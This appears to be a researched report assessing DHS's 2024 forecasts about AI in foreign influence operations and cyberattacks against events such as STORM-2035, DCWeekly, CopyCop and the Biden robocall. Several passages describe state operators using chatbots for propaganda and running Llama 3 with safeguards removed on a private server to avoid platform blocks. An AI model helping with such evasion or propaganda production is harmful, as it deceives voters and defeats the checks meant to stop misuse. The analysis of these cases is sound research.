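# The DHS Homeland Threat Assessment 2024 on AI in cyberattacks and election influence, checked against events

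## What did the report say about AI, and how can its judgments be checked?

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for border security, counterterrorism and the defense of civilian computer networks. In September 2023 its Office of Intelligence and Analysis released the *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (the Assessment), a public forecast of threats to the country. The analysts expected artificial intelligence to help foreign governments produce cheaper and more believable propaganda before the 2024 presidential election, and to help hackers reach more victims, faster and with less chance of detection. The election was two years ago, and there is now a good deal of evidence to check the forecast against.

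DHS wrote the report for the general public as well as for officials, and released it on 14 September 2023 (Benjamin, 2023, *Department of Homeland Security Releases 2024 Homeland Threat Assessment*). A new edition was to follow every September (Green, 2023, *US faces most diverse, complex security challenges in DHS history*). The report's stated scope was "the most direct, pressing threats to our Homeland during the next year," a period that ended in mid-September 2024, about seven weeks before the vote on 5 November. But the election passages refer to the vote itself, so evidence from the last weeks of the campaign should also count.

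AI is a minor subject in the Assessment, whose 27 numbered pages deal mostly with terrorism, fentanyl, migration, attacks on infrastructure and Chinese economic practices. AI appears on seven pages, usually for a sentence or two, and two of those mentions matter little to this report. On page 8, DHS said that AI in biotechnology research could lead, by design or by accident, to new chemical compounds that endanger public health. On page 17, it noted in half a sentence that foreign adversaries were exploring AI.

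### Four judgments

What remains concerns influence operations and cyberattacks. An influence operation is a covert or deceptive effort, here by a foreign state, to shape what an audience believes or does. DHS had mostly generative AI in mind, meaning software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. Its claims come down to four:

1. AI tools "probably will help these actors bolster their malign information campaigns" (page 6). The actors are foreign states, and the help is "low-cost, synthetic text-, image-, and audio-based content with higher quality."
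2. Russia, China and Iran are "likely to use AI technologies to improve the quality and breadth" of influence operations aimed at US audiences (page 19). The setting is the run-up to the 2024 election.
3. AI allows attackers to "compromise more victims" and makes for "larger-scale, faster, efficient, and more evasive cyber attacks" (page v, with a weaker version on page 18).
4. Adversaries who spy on critical infrastructure use "AI-generative software programs to enhance social engineering tactics" (page 20). Social engineering means tricking a person into giving up information, access or money.

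For the first judgment DHS gave a reason. Chatbots supply endless text that is "more idiomatically correct," so foreign operatives can publish more and sound more credible. It also gave three examples, all from before September 2023. Hundreds of websites had used a publicly available chatbot to generate content. In April a news site under Chinese government control, using a generative AI platform, pushed a claim that the United States was running a laboratory in Kazakhstan to make biological weapons for use against China. In June a social media account of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, made and shared a deepfake that disparaged the US president and other Western leaders. (A deepfake is realistic audio, image or video, made with AI, of something that did not happen.)

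These examples show little more than that the tools were in use. DHS did not say that foreign states ran the hundreds of websites, and only some of the sites' content was false or misleading. The false laboratory story had circulated before any AI platform was involved. RT posted its deepfake from its own account, and DHS described Russian use of the new technology as limited to "select cases." DHS gave no Iranian example, although the second judgment also names Iran.

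DHS's judgments concern what foreign states would do and how good their material would be. It did not forecast that AI-made content would change votes or the election result.

### Where the text is easy to misread

DHS states the third judgment more strongly in some places than in others. In the executive summary, it first predicts that accessible AI tools "likely will bolster our adversaries' tactics," then says in the present tense that cyber actors "use AI to develop new tools and accesses," resulting in larger and more evasive attacks. Someone who reads only the summary will conclude that this was already happening in 2023.

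Page 18 is much more guarded than the summary. It says attackers "have begun testing the capabilities of AI-developed malware" (software written to damage, spy on or take over a computer) and of AI-assisted software development. The targets included pipelines and railways. According to the same page, these technologies "have the potential to enable" larger, faster and stealthier attacks, and China was developing AI that "could undermine US cyber defenses." The summary presented this testing and potential as accomplished fact. The body is more specific, so it is the better guide to what the analysts believed, although busy people read the summary.

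The summary also makes a firmer claim about influence operations than the body of the report does, though the difference is smaller. It says states "are using AI to create more believable" campaigns, while page 6 says the tools are "probably" helping. The examples support the claim that states are using AI, but DHS offered no evidence on whether anyone found the results more believable.

The Assessment's page on financially motivated cybercrime, page 26, does not mention AI. It covers ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and e-mail hacking schemes that had cost over $2.7 billion in 2022. It also describes criminals' new methods in some detail, including encrypting only parts of a file to save time. E-mail schemes rely heavily on social engineering, so a warning about AI-written lures or cloned voices would have fit naturally on this page. The fourth judgment does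 link AI to social engineering, but only for intelligence collection, so it is not a prediction about fraud.

DHS made no explicit forecast of a rise in AI-enabled fraud, so a rise during 2024 would not confirm one. Criminals do fall under the third judgment, because "cyber actors" is a broad term. Press coverage helps explain why people came away with a different impression. Nextgov's *Nation-state actors are exploiting AI for discord and attacks, DHS warns* (2023) put financially motivated attacks and the line about larger and more evasive attacks into a single sentence. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, told readers to expect an "uptick" in adversaries' use of AI over the next year and described the document as full of predictions.

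On page 19, DHS expected hackers to target election-related networks, officials' personal devices and poorly configured public websites, and to send deceptive messages to state officials. Some of those messages would be spear-phishing, which is social engineering by a message written for one chosen target. None of this depends on AI, so attempts on election networks in 2024 would confirm that forecast but would not show whether the AI judgments were right.

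### Scoring a "likely"

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates US intelligence agencies, officially defines words like "likely" as ranges of probability for those agencies in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The scale has seven steps, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). "Likely" and "probable" (or "probably") both mean 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" starts at 80 percent.

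The DHS intelligence office belongs to the intelligence community, so the directive applies to it. However, the Assessment contains no key to its probability words, and it mixes "likely" and "probably," which come from two parallel sets of terms. ODNI discourages such mixing and requires anyone who does it to include an explanatory note, which DHS did not do. The analysts also may not have had the numbers in mind. An essay on intelligence reform in The Cipher Brief estimates, half in jest, that analysts use the scale less than 30 percent of the time, and calls it cumbersome. The range of 55 to 80 percent is therefore only the best available reading of "likely."

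A probability forecast can be graded with a Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier devised in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no event, the score is (p − o)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, from 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right to 1 for one who was certain and wrong. If p is 0.675, the midpoint of the "likely" range, the score is (0.675 − 1)², or 0.106, if the event happens and 0.675², or 0.456, if it does not. Using either end of the range instead would change these scores considerably.

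| Probability read into "likely" | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.203 | 0.303 |
| 0.675 | 0.106 | 0.456 |
| 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.640 |

For comparison, someone who answers "50 percent" to everything always scores 0.25. An analyst whose "likely" events came true exactly 67.5 percent of the time would average 0.219, only slightly better. Even a very good analyst therefore gains little by this measure from a long run of "likely" judgments, and in the Assessment only the first two AI judgments carry a probability word of their own. Those two overlap so heavily that they are close to being one forecast, so no score computed from them can separate skill from luck.

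It is even harder to decide whether the predicted event happened. The second judgment has no threshold for how much better the quality or how much wider the breadth must be. On a loose reading, a single AI-made video from RT would be enough. RT had posted one three months before DHS published, so the forecast would already have been true of Russia on the day it appeared. It is also unclear whether "use" includes preparing AI-made fakes but never releasing them, as operatives working for China and Iran did for the 2020 election, according to CNN (2024).

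The judgment also names three countries. If "likely" applies to each separately, at 0.675, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all three use AI this way is 0.675³, or about 31 percent, while the chance that at least one does is about 97 percent. Their decisions are surely not independent, since all three have access to similar tools, so the true figures are closer together. Still, DHS did not specify how to read the sentence, so it could be a bold forecast or a nearly empty one.

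The third and fourth judgments are hard to score for a different reason. "Cyber actors use AI" is a statement about the present that was either true or false in September 2023. DHS attached no probability to it, so scoring it as 100 percent would mean inventing a forecast. The weaker version on page 18 is no easier to score, because a technology can have the "potential" to do something it never does, and no event in 2024 could have shown the sentence to be wrong. ODNI asks analysts to state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome because "clarity of meaning permits assessment for accuracy." It also asks them to separate underlying information from their own judgments. The AI passages often don't meet either standard.

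Evidence for the first two judgments would be documented use of AI by each of the three states against American audiences before 5 November 2024, with some sign that AI made the material better, cheaper or more plentiful. Cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, such as staged or selectively cut video, do not count. Evidence for the third judgment would be attacks in which AI made a visible difference to scale, speed or stealth, and evidence for the fourth would be spies using AI to write or improve their lures.

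### What officials said next

DHS addressed the subject again during the campaign in *Risk in Focus*, a guide for election officials from its cyber agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA wrote that for the 2024 cycle, generative AI would "likely not introduce new risks" but might amplify existing ones.

The Office of Intelligence and Analysis sounded more worried in a bulletin it sent to state and local officials on 17 May 2024, which journalists soon obtained. It wrote that generative AI would likely give foreign and domestic actors "enhanced opportunities for interference." *DHS warns of threats to election posed by artificial intelligence* (Margolin and Pezenik, 2024) has the longest extracts. The analysts imagined fake clips announcing that a polling station had closed or that voting hours had changed. They stressed timing, since officials need time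 to debunk a fake, and warned that a well-timed deepfake could provoke violence. But they judged a large-scale attack on the election "less likely," CNN reported, because of the risk of detection and because the United States runs its elections through many separate local systems.

The bulletin was broader than the Assessment because it included domestic actors as well as foreign ones. In 2023, DHS had tied AI in the election to foreign states. By May 2024, the most prominent example was a domestic robocall that used an AI-made imitation of President Biden's voice to urge people not to vote in New Hampshire's January primary. A New Orleans magician told CNN that he had made it at the request of a political consultant who worked for a rival Democratic candidate. The bulletin flagged the call. None of the Assessment's four judgments covered such a case.

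The next annual edition appeared on 2 October 2024, five weeks before the vote. It said Russian operatives had used generative AI to create fake websites that looked like American news outlets, according to *Russia, Iran, China expected to use AI* (Hesson, 2024). Daily Sabah reported that it also described Iranian operatives who had posed as activists online to encourage protests over Gaza. That tactic does not require AI. On cyberattacks, DHS now expected attackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their ability to develop malware and other hacking tools, in a passage that MeriTalk quoted, and to improve their social engineering. This was a much weaker claim than the one in the 2023 summary, and closer to what page 18 of the 2023 edition had said.

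The intelligence community's own review of the election would be the obvious check on the two influence judgments. ODNI published such reviews after the two previous federal elections. According to CBS News, the agencies concluded in their public findings on 2020 that China had considered trying to change the outcome and decided against it. ODNI (2023) released the review of the 2022 midterms on 18 December 2023, thirteen months after the vote.

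A review exists for 2024, but the public has not seen it. House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) say it is titled "Foreign Threats to the 2024 US Election" and dated 21 January 2025. They note that the law requires publication within 60 days of the end of an election cycle. Senators Alex Padilla and Mark Warner had already complained in a U.S. Senate letter (2025) that Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, had chosen not to release it. ODNI did publish a declassified memo with a similar title, *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024), but analysts wrote it in October 2024, before votes were counted.

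*No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found* (Matishak, 2026) gives the fullest account of the classified review, based on unnamed sources. The sources said that Russia, Iran and China had all run influence campaigns, that Russia's was the most significant and favored Donald Trump, and that the agencies had found no evidence of successful interference by any foreign adversary. The findings they described did not concern AI. In September 2026 the sources expected a public version soon, but none had appeared by early December.

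US officials now publish less about foreign threats to elections. In March 2026 the intelligence agencies left these threats out of their annual worldwide threat assessment, for the first time in nearly a decade according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn't address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). Gabbard told senators that the agencies were still watching for them. Before the 2026 midterms, officials said they would issue no declassified warnings to the public, Matishak reported, whereas in 2024 officials sometimes issued such statements more than once a week. The 2024 statements, including ODNI's September finding that AI was speeding up foreign influence work without transforming it, are still the closest thing to an official assessment of the first two judgments.

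## Did Russia, Iran and China use generative AI to influence the 2024 election?

All three countries used generative AI on American audiences during the campaign, but US intelligence agencies saw only Russia and Iran use it to influence the election itself. The agencies set out this position six weeks before the vote in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024). It is relevant to the Assessment's first two judgments, which concern cheaper and better synthetic content and the three states' use of it before the election. There is plenty of evidence that all three states used AI, but it is harder to tell whether AI made their material cheaper or better. Only one operation left enough data for a proper comparison.

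### The record by country

Russia made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Some of it depicted prominent Americans, and some exploited divisive issues such as immigration. According to ODNI, the content fit Russia's wider effort to help Donald Trump and damage Kamala Harris. ODNI added that Russia had released and spread the material to varying degrees, so ODNI's count may include content that hardly anyone saw.

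One Russian campaign, Doppelganger, ran copies of real news sites at lookalike web addresses. In September 2024, the Justice Department seized 32 of its domains and said that Russian companies had run the campaign under Kremlin direction, partly to influence the presidential election. DFRLab's *Doppelganger* (2024) shows a fake Washington Post article with an AI-generated image of President Biden losing a race against Trump. But AI played a modest part in the campaign as the department described it. The operators used AI tools for some of their paid social media advertisements, but their basic method, registering addresses such as washingtonpost.pm to imitate washingtonpost.com, doesn't require AI.

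AI was more central to a network of fake accounts on X that the Justice Department disrupted in July 2024. A deputy editor-in-chief at RT had led development of the software behind it. In early 2023, with the Kremlin's approval and money, an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up an organization that used the network. The software used elements of AI to invent people, many of them supposedly American, and the operators used their accounts to promote Russian government messages. The department seized two domains and searched 968 accounts, and X suspended the accounts that were still active.

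The department's examples date from October and November 2023 and concern Ukraine and the Russian view of history. For instance, an account posing as a Minneapolis resident posted a video of Vladimir Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from the Russian forces of the Second World War. One account posing as an American replied to a candidate for federal office, but that reply was also about Ukraine. The network is therefore good evidence for the first judgment, but weaker evidence that Russia used AI to affect the election.

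It is also unclear how much AI added to the network's credibility. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), a joint advisory with Canadian and Dutch agencies, describes three kinds of bot. The busiest kind had a full profile with an AI-generated photo. Another had an almost empty profile and mostly "liked" other posts. The operators built the third kind without AI, using data collected on the web, and the FBI thought these bots looked the most legitimate.

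Iran used AI to write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. It aimed them at voters on the left and the right and covered subjects such as the war in Gaza and the presidential candidates.

It is less clear whether China used generative AI to influence the election. Pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors and profile pictures to stir up arguments among Americans about drug use, immigration and abortion, but ODNI found no specific Chinese operation that used AI to target US election outcomes. China could probably have mounted one, since it had run an extensive AI influence operation during Taiwan's elections earlier in the year, according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries’ generative AI use isn’t fooling the masses*.

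The second judgment holds for China if it is read literally, because DHS wrote of operations "targeting US audiences" and China's operations did that. But the sentence appears in a passage about the 2024 election season, and most readers would take it as a forecast about the election. The public evidence supports that narrower forecast only for Russia and Iran.

### STORM-2035, an Iranian operation

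The best-documented Iranian case is STORM-2035, Microsoft's name for a network of fake news sites. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), published on 9 August, described four sites aimed at American voters. They belonged to a broader campaign that had run in four languages since at least 2020. One site, Nio Thinker, insulted Trump for liberal readers, and another, Savannah Time, posed as a conservative local outlet in Georgia.

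Microsoft examined the sites' source code and articles and found signs of AI. The operators probably used AI tools to rephrase articles stolen from US publications, which hid the origin of the text, and to write titles and keywords that would attract search traffic.

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, followed up this lead and banned a group of accounts a week later. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024), the operators had used ChatGPT to write long articles on US politics and world events, which they published on five websites posing as progressive or conservative outlets. They had also used it to write short comments in English and Spanish, which they posted through a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. They produced some of the comments by asking ChatGPT to rewrite other people's posts.

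The main subjects were Gaza, Israel's presence at the Olympics and the US election. One account used the hashtag #DumpKamala and another #DumpTrump. The operators also posted about fashion and beauty, possibly to look like ordinary users.

OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) later gave a fuller account. The articles were typically 700 to 900 words long. Because OpenAI could see what the ChatGPT users were doing, it could link the websites to the social media accounts for the first time. Meta then confirmed that the Instagram account was connected to an Iranian network it had disrupted in December 2022. One user had asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones, but OpenAI did not find the article posted anywhere.

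The operation had little impact. Most of the posts that OpenAI identified drew few or no likes, shares or comments, and it found no sign that people were sharing the articles on social media. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6. Category 2 means activity on several platforms without evidence that real people picked up the content. OpenAI has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product had little effect, but Microsoft had not seen significant amplification of the sites on social media either.

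The operators came back, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that wrote prompts in Persian and generated tweets in batches of about a dozen. A typical tweet got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

Foreign operatives used a chatbot to write as Americans, in more than one language, which is very close to what DHS had predicted. It is much less clear that AI increased their output. Nobody has published figures for the network before and after it adopted AI. One of its sites, EvenPolitics, was publishing only about ten articles a week in 2024, which a single writer could manage.

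### DCWeekly, before and after AI

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the same operation with and without AI to find out whether AI makes propaganda easier to produce or better. They studied DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet and listed invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Its operators used it to spread fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, and published a steady supply of other news around them to make the site look real.

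At first, the operators copied this other news almost word for word, largely from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. Around 20 September 2023, about six days after DHS released the Assessment, they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News and Russian state media.

The researchers could date the change because the wording suddenly became original, while the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles other outlets had published the same day. One article included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Others contained stray notes from the model that revealed its instructions, which included favoring Republicans and Trump and taking a cynical tone about the US government and NATO. The operators also had AI score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to use.

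Wack and colleagues collected a nearly complete record of the site and analyzed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as before. The researchers used an earlier, busier period as their baseline because output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated AI's effect on output.

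The subject matter changed as well:

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of topics in an average article (entropy) | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Mentions guns (score from 0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

For the first row, a statistical model estimated the share pᵢ of each article that belonged to each of 28 topics. An article's entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is zero if the article covers a single topic and rises as it spreads over more. Average entropy rose by 55 percent. The average measures how many topics a typical article mixes, so a site could cover many more subjects in single-topic articles without raising it. The wider range of sources is simpler evidence of breadth.

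The other rows compare June with October 2023, using a language model's scores for how well each description fits an article. Hamas attacked Israel that October, but the scores for guns and crime still rose when the researchers controlled for discussion of Israel and Ukraine.

To test whether the rewritten articles were as convincing as the copied ones, the team ran a survey experiment with 880 American adults. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Participants rated their agreement with an article's main claim and the website's credibility on five-point scales. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above the baseline. The copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants rated the site about equally credible in both periods (p = 0.513).

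The operators got more articles with no detectable loss of persuasiveness. That supports DHS on quantity but does not show the "higher quality" it expected. It also does not fully test DHS's reasoning, which was that chatbots would help because their text is more idiomatic, presumably than what foreign operatives write themselves. Here the AI articles were compared with articles copied from existing news and opinion sites, so the operators already had idiomatic English without AI.

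The before-and-after design has other limits. The operators changed their sources when they adopted AI, and they may also have changed their staff or budget, so AI may not account for all of the extra output. The change of topics could have been accidental. Wack and colleagues also had no information on what the site cost to run. Articles would have become cheaper to produce if spending stayed the same, but that assumption is plausible rather than proven. The study covered only one site, and its data end eleven months before the election.

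Evidence from 2024 supports the same conclusion about quantity. On 9 May 2024 the security company Recorded Future first reported on a related network that it calls CopyCop. *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024), also from Recorded Future, reports that the network registered 120 new web domains, nearly all of them over the next three days. The sites carried more than 1,000 profiles of fake journalists and published altered versions of news articles within 24 hours of the originals. The names Trump and Biden appeared far more often than any others. Hesson reported that DHS also cited Russia's AI-made news sites in its October 2024 edition. But in early June CopyCop's AI-written articles were getting little or no amplification on social media, and Recorded Future expected targeted content to matter more.

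### Faster, but not transformed

ODNI concluded that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects" of foreign influence operations but had not revolutionized them. Connecticut Public's *U.S. officials say Russia is embracing AI for its election influence efforts* (2024) reports an ODNI official saying that AI was making it easier for Russia and Iran to tailor content quickly and more convincingly. AI also helped with translation. But CyberScoop reported that an official at the same briefing said the quality was "not as believable as you might expect" and that various tools could often identify the material. These accounts are compatible because AI may improve on an operative's earlier work and still produce something that detection tools catch.

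Microsoft was more skeptical. Its analysts had seen nearly all the foreign groups they followed try AI, but by August 2024 many of those groups had gone back to older methods, such as simple digital edits, real content with a false description, and trusted logos on false information. This casts doubt on the forecast that AI would improve the quality of influence material, because the groups would have had little reason to go back if it had clearly done so.

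ODNI said foreign actors faced three obstacles: getting around the restrictions in many AI tools without being caught, developing sophisticated models of their own, and targeting and distributing the content well. Officials said the actors were behind on all three. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), the agencies expected more influence activity before the vote, including AI-generated or AI-enhanced posts, but they did not revise the September finding.

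STORM-2035 ran into the first and third obstacles because OpenAI caught its operators and hardly anyone engaged with their posts. Others were already finding a way around the first obstacle. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, issued on 31 December 2024, describes a Moscow organization, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, that worked with Russian military intelligence. The Center built its own server for generative AI tools because foreign hosting services would have blocked its activity. Military intelligence helped pay for the server, the rent on the apartment that housed it, and a network of at least 100 websites.

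Running AI tools on a private server is much easier than developing a sophisticated model, and the operators did not need their own. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) linked CopyCop to the same Moscow center and found that it was probably using two versions of Meta's openly available Llama 3 with the safeguards removed. CopyCop had created more than 300 websites that year and had added content in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili.

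Distributing the content was still the hard part, and Recorded Future saw only marginal improvement in the network's methods. The network's targeted fabrications, some of them deepfakes, regularly attracted real engagement with help from pro-Russian influencers. But 29 of its 35 new sites for American readers had so far published only rewritten news.

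## Did AI-made content reach or sway American voters?

Americans saw a good deal of AI-made political content in 2024, but most of the foreign operations known to have used AI reached few people. Nobody has shown that AI content changed the election result. That doesn't count against the Assessment, because DHS had not forecast that it would. Testing the forecast requires knowing whether people found the material "more believable," which is harder to measure than how many people it reached.

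### How far the content spread

OpenAI can see what its users generate and then look for the same text online, which makes it one of the better sources on reach. In *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024), OpenAI reported that it had seen no election-related operation go viral or build a lasting audience by using its models. It had disrupted four networks that produced at least some election content. One, in Rwanda, dealt only with that country's election. Another, an Israeli company, briefly generated comments about India's election. Only the Iranian network STORM-2035 and A2Z, which mostly posted about Azerbaijan and its neighbors, touched American politics. Real people occasionally replied to A2Z's posts.

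OpenAI placed all four operations in Category Two of the Breakout Scale. Nimmo proposed the scale in a Brookings Institution paper, *The Breakout Scale*, because researchers can rarely find out what an operation's audience thought, but they can see where its content spread.

| Category | What has happened |
|---|---|
| One | The content stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community on several platforms, or in several communities on one platform |
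| Three | It spreads in several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

A low category means that content did not spread far, but it may still have convinced the people it reached. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes the related criticism that the scale suits operations that try to go viral but has limits for others. A message sent privately to a few thousand voters in a swing state would get a low rating even if it worked. Engagement can also be fake. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes another Category Two network, which posted about Hong Kong fugitives and then supplied the replies from its own accounts.

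The larger gap in OpenAI's evidence is that it covers only OpenAI's models, so it would not include Russian operators who ran AI tools on their own server.

*What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024) reports that on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram, AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all fact-checked misinformation during the year's major elections. Clegg was then Meta's president for global affairs. The denominator is misinformation on every subject, so the AI share of political falsehoods could be higher, although people often quote the figure as that share. The figure also counts fact-checkers' ratings, not views, and combines the U.S. election with ten others, including those in India, Brazil and the European Union.

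Clegg added that AI had given covert networks only "incremental" gains in productivity. Meta stopped most of Doppelganger's attempts to reach Americans in October and November before any user saw them. But other Russian operators posted their fake election videos on X and Telegram, which Meta's figures do not cover.

AI images were common on X. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) cites an estimate that AI had generated roughly 12 percent of the images in ordinary users' posts there about the 2024 presidential election. This is compatible with Meta's figure of "less than 1 percent", since many AI images are jokes or decoration that no fact-checker would rate, but it makes Meta's figure a poor guide to how much AI content voters saw.

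### Fakes that needed no AI

The most cited case for skepticism is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide and found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. Many of these involved ordinary campaigning. For example, one candidate in California who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to read out typed messages when he met voters.

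For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. One video in the database turned out to show a hired actor and use no AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI makes fakes cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute, and that distribution is the bottleneck. They also think demand for false claims matters more than supply. People readily accept and share false claims that fit what they already believe, and are hard to fool with claims that don't. Additional fakes therefore compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan say this applies best to close, polarized races in which both parties can already reach voters, which fairly describes the United States in 2024.

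The cost estimates weaken the Assessment less than they appear to. A few hundred dollars is a small expense for one video, but making several hundred videos at that price would be expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI brings the cost of making misinformation close to zero, and DHS's first judgment included "low-cost" content. They dispute that cheap production leads to influence, a step DHS left mostly unstated.

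The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, documented misinformation about the 2024 US election and found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. Kapoor and Narayanan report even wider gaps abroad, including more than 20 cheap fakes for every deepfake in Bangladesh. These counts don't show which kind more people saw or believed.

One of the best-known Russian fakes of the campaign used no AI. In the video, a woman claims that Kamala Harris hit her with a car and drove away. *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reports that the story was fabricated and the scene staged. Analysts traced it to a Russian network they call Storm-1516, which used similar methods to attack trust in the vote in Pennsylvania and Georgia. The network used an actor even though AI video tools were easy to get by then. This suggests its operators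 did not think AI would make the story more believable, although habit may also explain the choice.

The security expert Bruce Schneier told Tuquero that AI had not driven the spread of two of the main domestic falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks either. These were the story that Haitian immigrants in Ohio were eating pets and the false claims about federal hurricane relief. Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, repeated the pet story, and AI images about it appeared afterward.

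### The Biden robocall

The New Hampshire robocall was the best-documented attempt to use an AI fake to keep Americans from voting. Investigators established nearly every step of it, which is rare for a deepfake, but it was domestic, so it does not test the Assessment's judgments.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote a script for a call in President Biden's voice and included "malarkey," a favorite word of Biden's. According to the Federal Communications Commission's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer e-mailed the script to a New Orleans magician on the morning of Saturday, 20 January 2024. The magician used ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software and sent back two versions 76 minutes later. Kramer's father paid him $150 on his son's behalf. Tuquero reports that the magician said the audio cost $1 and took 20 minutes to make.

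The recording told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election," falsely implying that voting in the New Hampshire primary would prevent them from voting in November. Kramer gave a calling company a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the phone number of a former state party chair, who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The company placed 9,581 calls on Sunday evening, two days before the primary.

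People soon began calling the former chair. One woman said President Biden had called her, and she asked to be taken off the list. She seems to have believed the voice was his, but there is no estimate of how many others did or how many stayed home. Biden, who was not on the ballot, won the primary on write-in votes.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It calculated the fine at $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it had verified, then doubled the total because the offense was serious. The offense was displaying a false caller ID, which is illegal whether or not a call uses AI. Lingo Telecom, a phone company that carried some of the calls, settled for $1 million.

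New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI. His defense argued that the suppression law did not cover a primary the national party had not sanctioned, that the message never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). On 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). That November a federal judge in a civil case ordered him to pay $22,500 to three voters after he failed to appear in court. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he refuses to pay either that sum or the FCC's fine.

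AI made the recording quick and cheap, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message. The fake reached voters through the voter list, the borrowed phone number and the calling company, none of which required AI.

The case also shows that a campaign's rating on the Breakout Scale need not reflect its effect on voters. Within three weeks of the calls, the FCC confirmed that its limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-cloned voices. If the scale were applied to a phone campaign, that policy response would probably put the calls in Category Six, whether or not they kept any voters home.

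### What the skeptics may be missing

A database can include only the fakes that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that WIRED's may be missing many entries, though they note that a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which covers a longer period, has only 133. Convincing fakes are harder to spot than clumsy ones, so the databases probably understate how deceptive AI content can be, though by an unknown amount.

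A fake can also do harm without fooling anyone. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University who helped build a separate database of political deepfakes, told Tuquero that they had been used "seemingly quite effectively" to stir partisan hostility. Most of the incidents in his database were satire. A picture of Harris as a communist or Trump as a criminal could plausibly make viewers dislike the candidate more, even if they know it is fake. But Schiff was describing what he had observed, not a measured change in attitudes. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College, who studied memes from the campaign, found that AI images spread less than traditional ones.

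Politicians can also exploit the mere existence of deepfakes. Trump falsely said that the crowd at a Harris rally was AI-generated. DHS's AI judgments did not cover this tactic, which requires no AI content.

The most substantial reply is a working paper by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues, which has the same title as the DCWeekly study, *Generative Propaganda*. They interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around those countries' 2024 elections, including fact-checkers, officials, political consultants and influencers. They found that deception was not the main use of AI in either place. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid legal trouble. One consultant described making an image deliberately cartoonish because people who liked the message did not care whether it was real.

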